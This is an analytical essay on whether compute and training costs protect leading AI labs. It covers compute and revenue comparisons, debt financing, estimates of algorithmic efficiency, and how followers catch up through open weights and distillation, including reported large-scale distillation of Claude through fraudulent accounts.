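In April 2026, OpenAI told its investors that its lead in compute would be decisive, in a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI put its capacity at 1.9 gigawatts for 2025 and Anthropic's at 1.4, and expected the gap to widen. Within four months, Anthropic was ahead in revenue. You and Bye put its annualised revenue at $65 billion by the end of July, up from $9 billion at the start of the year, while OpenAI's had tripled in twelve months to just over $40 billion. The comparison favours Anthropic, which counts the full price of sales through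 cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share. But this accounting difference cannot by itself explain why Anthropic's revenue grew sevenfold in seven months.

The labs also used their compute differently. OpenAI serves around a billion people, whereas about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 70% as much total capacity as OpenAI. If 60% of Anthropic's capacity and half of OpenAI's went into research, in line with their spending that year, Anthropic had about 80% as much research capacity. Measured by spending over the whole year, it had only about half of OpenAI's research compute. Anthropic got better commercial results with less compute, which is evidence against ranking labs by compute alone.

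OpenAI was right, though, that a shortage would hurt. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes how Anthropic's capacity fell behind demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. When Anthropic restricted use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Anthropic later bought more capacity at short notice and at a premium because it had bought too little earlier.

The history of xAI supports the same conclusion. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model reached third place on a widely used leaderboard within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. By the end of 2025 xAI had more than 600,000 H100 equivalents, but it had not achieved comparable success with customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that xAI then agreed to rent Anthropic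 its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Google also rented compute from xAI. The chips were worth more to xAI as rentals than for competing with Anthropic, which could use revenue from its popular product to rent compute that a rival had already built.

Meta had money and chips but had fallen behind. In late 2025 it offered researchers enormous pay packages and promised its new AI division industry-leading amounts of compute. In October 2026 it introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full and claimed state-of-the-art results on tasks for AI agents. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its capability index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That score does not cover the Full version, but it suggests that Meta had rejoined the leading group without overtaking the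 leader. Meta could pay for this return because it had a large advertising business, so high training costs did not protect the leading labs well against a rival with that much money.

All the contenders in these cases had compute that almost nobody else could match, so compute is a condition of entry. Above that level, the labs with more compute did not consistently earn more revenue. Compute may still come to protect the leading labs if revenue from a good model pays for the compute that produces the next one. Anthropic's lease from xAI is an example of this, but it also shows how a lab that starts with less can catch up.

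### Whether financing is a limit

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt raised for those plans. Much of it was arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so it is a test of whether investors would lend against growth that had not yet happened.

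In the largest deal, a company that exists only for this transaction borrows $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages. It buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom has promised to cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. A further $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and sublease to Anthropic. Google has agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

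Lenders charge 5.75% on $24 billion of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. Part of the difference arises because the backed debt is also repaid first, so Broadcom's guarantee is worth at most 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Some investors also accepted more direct exposure to Anthropic through the unbacked debt.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the frontier. This is reasonable for Anthropic and OpenAI but less so for a newcomer, which has no comparable revenue and no supplier ready to guarantee its debts. You and Bye found that, apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, every company devoted mainly to developing models had annualised revenue below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of those two companies' combined AI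 revenue, according to Epoch AI.

The Information presents the contrary view that capital, rather than compute, is the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and draws on a discussion with executives of three specialised cloud companies. The disagreement is partly about whom the limit affects, since lenders can be generous to a leading lab with strong backers while smaller companies struggle to borrow. The backers' own funds are also limited. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

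Money may also not be enough if the leading labs take up most of the supply of AI compute. At the end of 2025, the five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI alone used 10–15%. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and grow a third faster than world supply. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. A new entrant would then have to outbid them for chips or wait for factories to make more.

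### Suppliers that are also rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so part of any advantage from compute goes to the companies that rent it to them. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind used slightly less than half of that. Google could give DeepMind more, but it earns money by renting chips to Anthropic.

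As Forlini reports, Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's compute, compete with it, invest in it and buy its models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first, or learn things about its business that help them compete. Their investments and the income from renting it compute give them reasons to want Anthropic to succeed, but not necessarily at the expense of their own models.

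In 2024 Korinek and Vipra worried that OpenAI depended so heavily on Microsoft that Microsoft could severely harm it. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models. OpenAI has since signed deals with Google and Amazon. Anthropic spent years building software that distributes its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. In autumn 2026 it also began signing leases for its own data centres under its Anthropic Direct programme, although partners will still provide the buildings and power and manage the sites.

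A lab that can move work between suppliers has bargaining power only if another supplier has spare capacity. The rise in GPU rental prices during 2026 transferred some of the labs' gains to chip owners. Long contracts protect a lab from further increases and keep rivals from using that capacity, but they become a burden if demand falls. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, a small fraction of its compute commitments.

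### What buyers pay for the best model

In November 2024, there was little sign that customers would pay a high price for the best model. Korinek and Vipra calculated from users' ratings that OpenAI's top model would beat Google's on only about 55% of requests. The labs competed so hard that their prices barely covered the cost of running the models. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. It could hardly have kept such a margin if customers had thought a cheaper model would do just as well.

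That does not mean they always bought the most capable model. An August Financial Times report, relayed by Willison (2026), was headlined *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. According to the same report, 6,000 Anthropic customers spent at least $100,000 a year. Buyers evidently pay a great deal for a leading lab's models, but many choose one that is good enough for the task rather than the strongest available.

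Changes in market share also suggest that customers are willing to switch providers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to about 2,090 three years later, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. That 13% is hard to reconcile with You and Bye's revenue figures, so it probably reflects usage more than revenue. Although OpenAI lost nearly half its share, the four largest firms together still had 81% of the market.

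A Google researcher predicted much weaker protection for all the leading labs in a leaked memo, which the newsletter SemiAnalysis published in May 2023 under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked two months earlier, and hobbyists were already adapting it for around $100. The researcher argued that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were nearly as good, and that Google should work with open-source developers instead of trying to outdo them.

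The memo was right about how quickly others would follow. Goldstein and Salib note that open-weight developers such as DeepSeek consistently offer models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier. The memo was also right that OpenAI's lead was vulnerable, although Anthropic, which overtook OpenAI in revenue, keeps its models' weights private. Its prediction that people would not pay when free alternatives exist has failed so far, as OpenAI and Anthropic together earn more than $100 billion a year. The $100 figure also understates the cost of competing, because it covered only the adaptation of LLaMA, which Meta had already paid to train.

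## How fast training and running models gets cheaper

The argument that high training costs keep rivals out fails if they can get the same result more cheaply, and they can save some of the money by waiting. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in early 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later, an open-source program called nanochat could be used to train, for $73, a model that did equally well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six in that 600-fold fall, better learning algorithms for a factor of five, fitting the software to the chips for 2.5 and better training text for eight. The split is a guess, but several different kinds of progress clearly contributed.

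### Four kinds of saving

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of compute, with the hardware held fixed. If a new method needs a third of the compute to match an old one, it is three times as efficient. Researchers combine this with the physical amount of computing:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new method thus has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in units of the old method. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because most estimates also count gains from better training data.

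Discussions of falling costs often merge four savings:

| Saving | What gets cheaper | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | Each FLOP | Performance per dollar of successive chips |
| Training efficiency | Training a model to a given level | Scaling laws fitted to models of different years, or old designs trained again |
| Inference efficiency | Running a model at that level | The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, less the effect of cheaper chips |
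| Experimental efficiency | An experiment that gives a useful answer | No standard measure |

Chips improve steadily but slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses an Epoch AI estimate that their performance per dollar rises about 30% a year. A lab that rents chips may get none of that saving, since the rent for an H100 rose during 2026.

Training and inference efficiency can move in opposite directions, as when a lab trains a small model on extra text to make it cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that using ten to a hundred times as much training compute can cut inference compute about tenfold.

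Cheaper training does not necessarily make experiments cheaper. The cost of an experiment depends on how small a test can be while still predicting results in a full-size model, and on the cost of evaluating the trained model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose between 2024 and 2025 because newer models write much longer chains of reasoning. Running some models once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, cost thousands of dollars.

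### Comparing models from different years

The best-known estimate of training efficiency comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. In simplified form:

L = E + A/(N × 2^(t/T_N))^α + B/(D × 2^(t/T_D))^β

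Here t is the time since a reference date, T_N is the time progress takes to double the effective number of parameters, and T_D is the same for data. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the doubling time for effective compute, T_C, follows from 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. The median estimate of T_C was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. This means the compute needed for a given loss fell 2.7-fold a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rounds that range to 2–6 times a year.

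The formula assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given date. But some labs have better algorithms and data, and the labs with the most compute may well be among them. The fit can then fail to separate the effects of compute from those of time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the study's lead author, accepts the economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the upper end of the interval also rose from about 6 times a year to 64.

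A simpler method is to choose a level of capability and look for later models that reach it with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did this by putting many benchmarks on a common scale. Its main approach found that the compute needed falls sixfold a year, while an alternative fit gave twentyfold. Direct observation gave about tenfold, but individual cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold. There are few cases, and a single pair of models can produce an absurd rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Over a year, that rate would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

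Ho's personal best guess in 2026, including post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 for published estimates. Some of this spread is noise, but part of it comes from measuring different things, as controlled experiments make clearer.

### Training old designs again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared older and newer methods under matched training conditions. They took a small Transformer, the design nearly all language models use, replaced one modern component at a time with its predecessor, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The components and the switch from the LSTM, an earlier design that processes text strictly in sequence,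 together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so lists of individual improvements can greatly overstate their combined effect.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Above an assumed floor of 1.9, loss fell as compute to the power of −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM therefore needs more compute than the Transformer to reach the same loss, by a factor that grows with scale. This factor rose from about 8 to 29 in the experiments, and extrapolating the fitted curves gives 77 for a typical large model of 2017. Removing the post-2017 components from the Transformer changed its exponent only slightly, to −0.089.

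A gain that varies with the size of the training run is scale-dependent. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues get a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer accounts for 352-fold of it. Chinchilla's better split between parameters and text adds 3.7-fold, and everything else together adds 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. (Some later work uses 6,930-fold, from an earlier version of the paper.)

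The total gain is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Making the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain after those adjustments. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only about twentyfold, which is less than hardware improved.

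This also makes a yearly rate harder to interpret. Suppose labs had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and invented nothing else while their training runs kept growing. As Byrnes points out, their efficiency would still have appeared to rise every year relative to the LSTM, though it would not have risen relative to the Transformer.

Patel and Han (2026) ran a related experiment that also varied the data, described in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They paired publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score twelvefold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, with a one-standard-deviation range of 1.49 to 1.65. That is about 15-fold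 over six years, much less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two separate effects. The experiment leaves out tokenizers, synthetic data and anything that helps only bigger models, so its result is closer to a lower bound on a frontier lab's progress than to an estimate of it.

### The price of running a model

Companies publish their prices for inference. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues took the cheapest available price for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark to get the cost of running that benchmark. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. It fell 5.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9) on a mathematics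 test.

These prices include profit margins, which competition can squeeze without any technical progress. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, prices for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues removed the effect of cheaper chips and got 3.2-fold (90% interval: 1.5 to 6.8), or 1.17 log points a year. Their correction for chips was slightly too large. They divided by 1.43, as if hardware costs fell 30% a year, but a 30% rise in performance per dollar lowers costs by only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 gives 3.5-fold.

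The choice of models affects the estimate much more. Using all 72 observations of open-weight models, instead of only the 35 on the price frontier, lowers it from 3.2 to 0.85 (0.43 to 1.70), which means no detectable progress. The frontier sample is the better guide to what a careful buyer could get, but it includes few models and covers less than two years. The rate also depends on the level of performance. Before any adjustment for chips, the cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

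Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. It used prices per token from April 2023 to March 2025, according to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Prices per token make reasoning models look cheaper than they are, because these models need many more tokens for each answer. Progress in the first year or two after ChatGPT may also have been unusually fast.

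Byrnes thinks most of the threefold fall comes from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. As large models improve, the small models trained on their outputs improve too, and reach scores that once required a large model. If Byrnes is right, cheap inference depends on somebody continuing to pay for expensive training. While the cost of a fixed level of performance was falling, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year.

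Counting FLOP can also miss improvements in inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity therefore delivered about 1.8 times as much inference as a year earlier.

### Why the published rates disagree

Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four rates, measured in log points a year. The rate from inference prices (1.17) gets half the weight, and the other three share the rest equally: the 2024 estimate for language models (0.99), an estimate for image recognition (0.92) and the part of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' gain that doesn't depend on scale (0.09). The result is 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year.

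| Source | What it measures | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | The same, from rebuilt designs | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× (exponent gap ±25%) |
| Patel and Han | Training compute for a given benchmark score, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× (one standard deviation) |
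| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given level across benchmarks | Models up to 2025 | 6× | 2–50× (across model families) |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Inference cost for a given GPQA Diamond score, open-weight models | 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Four rates combined | Mixed | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× (95%) |
| Ho | Personal best guess for all training | Recent | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

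The pooled figure depends on judgement as much as on data. Leaving out the 0.09 component and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise it to 1.08, or about threefold a year. The components also measure different things, since one covers inference and the others training.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in how progress is measured. Estimates based on loss miss the gains from reasoning training. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models' advantage on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using about ten times the training compute. Labs have an incentive to prepare their models for benchmarks, however, so some of the progress measured by benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary use.

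Better data and distillation push the benchmark-based rates up further. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better training text accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress, though he saw signs that new architectures and training methods were beginning to matter more. Distillation can make efficiency gains look larger than they are, because most datasets ignore the cost of training the teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, a gain of more than thirtyfold if the teacher's training is left out. A rival that can use somebody else's teacher does avoid that cost, but the AI industry as a whole still has to pay it.

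The higher rates are therefore more relevant to competition, which depends on the cost of matching a given product. The lower rates are a safer guide to how far better methods could go with a fixed amount of compute, which matters in debates about self-improvement. For frontier training, the evidence from loss supports a rate of two- to threefold a year. Ho's tenfold rate is plausible if post-training and better data are counted, but it rests on much weaker measurements.

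### A gain that grows with the size of the run

The correction that DeepMind made with Chinchilla shows how a method can be almost worthless in a small training run and very valuable in a large one. Under OpenAI's 2020 advice, a lab with C FLOP to spend would choose about

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 parameters and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27 tokens

Putting these into the Chinchilla formula gives the loss the lab would get. One can then work out how little compute would reach the same loss with the best split. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues derive this ratio using DeepMind's original constants. The last column repeats the calculation with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected ones:

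| Compute under the old rule | Parameters | Tokens | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 270 million | 6.2 billion | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 220 billion | 75 billion | 7.3× | 3.9× |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.4 trillion | 260 billion | 46× | 17× |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the old rule gives 23 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best ratio and needs no correction. At 10²⁵ it gives one token for every 25 parameters, and a lab following it would waste nearly all its money on a model far too big for its training text. Labs may not have followed the rule that far, so the last row shows a hypothetical saving.

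At the earlier example's prices, a run of 10²¹ FLOP costs about $1,600 and one of 10²⁵ costs about $16 million. The correction would save a university group at the smaller scale between $500 and $750. A lab at the larger scale could get an equally good model for less than $1 million, or spend the full $16 million and get a much better one. DeepMind published the method, so both could use it, but only the lab with the large budget gained much. If most progress is of this kind, it adds to the advantage of the best-funded labs, although a smaller rival gets the same benefit once it can afford runs of that size.

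Other improvements may follow the same pattern. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to mixture-of-experts designs, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues counted as a constant twofold gain. Two studies found that this gain grows with compute, but they disagree about its size. One put it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward the success. Nobody has measured how its efficiency changes with compute, though. By contrast, the gains from filtering data seem to shrink or even reverse in large runs.

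Multiplying physical compute by a single efficiency figure oversimplifies how algorithms and compute combine to raise capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. Beyond that point, further improvements to algorithms add nothing until the lab can do a larger training run. Real progress lies somewhere between this case and simple multiplication.

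Gains that grow with scale are also easy to overlook. A researcher comparing the two rules at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have found no difference and might have dropped the idea. DeepMind needed more than 400 training runs at a range of sizes to find the error. Small tests can also make a change look better than it is. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that helped small models and then failed in large ones. A lab therefore has to test an idea at several sizes to see whether the gain grows or shrinks, and the largest tests cost the most.

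## How followers reach the same capability for less

A follower is a developer that reaches a level of capability after the leader does. It can skip many of the expensive tests because the leader has already found which ideas work at full scale. If followers can match a leading model for a small fraction of its cost, the last premise of the moat argument fails, and high training costs only delay the leader's competitors.

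Followers need large savings to keep up with the leading labs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether imitation can make up for a tenfold gap.

### Waiting, reading and hiring

The simplest way for a follower to save money is to wait. Better methods and cheaper chips together cut the cost of reaching a given result about threefold a year, provided the follower learns of the methods. Many methods are published in papers, as Chinchilla's was, and researchers who change employers take others with them.

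Leading labs benefit from the same channels. They read the same papers, and they can copy whatever DeepSeek publishes along with its weights. They also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the economics of innovation that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms with similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. An effect of that size is unlikely to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

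Rivals also learn from a finished product what is possible, even if its maker explains little. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team knew only the broad outline of the design. Its program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and took about half as much compute to train.

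Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 matched several of its benchmark scores 4.3 months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. But a follower that knows the whole method still has to train its own model, which takes perhaps three months, and the leader keeps improving during that time.

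### Building on open weights

A developer can avoid most of the pretraining bill by downloading another company's model and training it further. Prominent US developers, for example, have built products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

This route gives the borrower a model but not the knowledge to make the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. The borrower also depends on what other firms choose to release. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, while Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1.

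### Distillation

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. In the original version, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A rival that buys access to the teacher usually sees only the finished text, so it trains the student on that instead. It writes questions that cover the skills it wants, collects the teacher's answers and discards the bad ones.

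*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 in 2024, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it to train later models. A strong model can also grade the attempts of the model being trained, and those grades serve as the reward for reinforcement learning.

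DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family with about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
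| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored nearly as high as its teacher on MATH, a set of easier mathematics problems, but almost a third lower on AIME and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The smallest student's GPQA Diamond score was little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

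The compute saved varies just as much. To reach a given MATH score, the distilled models needed orders of magnitude less pretraining compute than ordinary ones, but on GPQA Diamond they needed only several times less. Savings across many skills are harder to measure. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

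Distillation transfers factual knowledge poorly, and OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse than the full-size versions on questions that depend on recall. It is also a weak substitute for the trial and error through which models learn to handle long, varied tasks. A follower that wants those abilities still has to build training environments and pay for its own reinforcement learning.

### How much distillation goes on

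The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

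If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, a figure Epoch AI uses, MiniMax collected around 130 billion tokens. That is more than thirty times what DeepSeek used to distil R1, and easily enough to affect a model. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these labs and supports restricting their access to chips.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a broader accusation against six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also pointed out that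 DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of distilled data. China rejected the accusation the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation at a meeting with American officials in July, calling it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, and labs routinely distil their own models. It objects to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms, which bar customers from using Claude to train competing models without permission.

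Sources also disagree about how much distillation contributed. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, a newsletter post on the model that Moonshot released in July 2026, concludes that distillation from American models contributed little, if anything.

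The evidence better supports describing distillation as one factor among several. A several-fold saving is valuable, but it leaves part of a tenfold gap for other methods to close. The number of exchanges indicates how hard the companies tried, but it doesn't measure how much their models gained. Measuring that gain would require training the same model with and without the distilled answers, and no lab has published such a comparison for a frontier model.

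### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose a leader spends C on a result, a follower can afford B, imitation divides the follower's cost by s, and the cost of the result falls by a factor of g each year. The follower has to wait t years:

t = ln(C ÷ (B × s)) ÷ ln(g)

With C at $1 billion, B at $50 million and g at 3, a follower that gains nothing from imitation waits about 2.7 years. If imitation also saves a factor of five, the wait falls to about 1.3 years. Other assumptions change the answer considerably:

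| Leader's cost | Follower's budget | Yearly fall in cost | Wait without imitation | Wait if imitation saves fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | 3× | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| $1 billion | $50 million | 10× | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| $1 billion | $150 million | 3× | 1.7 years | 3 months |
| $160 million | $50 million | 3× | 1.1 years | none |

Combining the tenfold rate with imitation probably counts some savings twice, because estimates that high already include gains from distillation. The formula also covers only the price of the final run, not the months a follower needs to collect data, train the model and release it. A wait of "none" therefore means that money no longer causes the delay.

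### Measured lags

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had matched Claude Fable 5.1, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Kimi's weights had come out in November, only 64 days after Fable 5.1 went on sale. If a training run takes about three months, Moonshot started before Fable 5.1 was available, so it can't have relied mainly on copying that model, though it could have learned from earlier ones.

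Open-weight models lag further behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity than in general capability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier as of October 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. For general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

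Benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, sometimes unintentionally. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, included tests with unpublished questions and put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Some of the difference between public and private results may be an artefact, however, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

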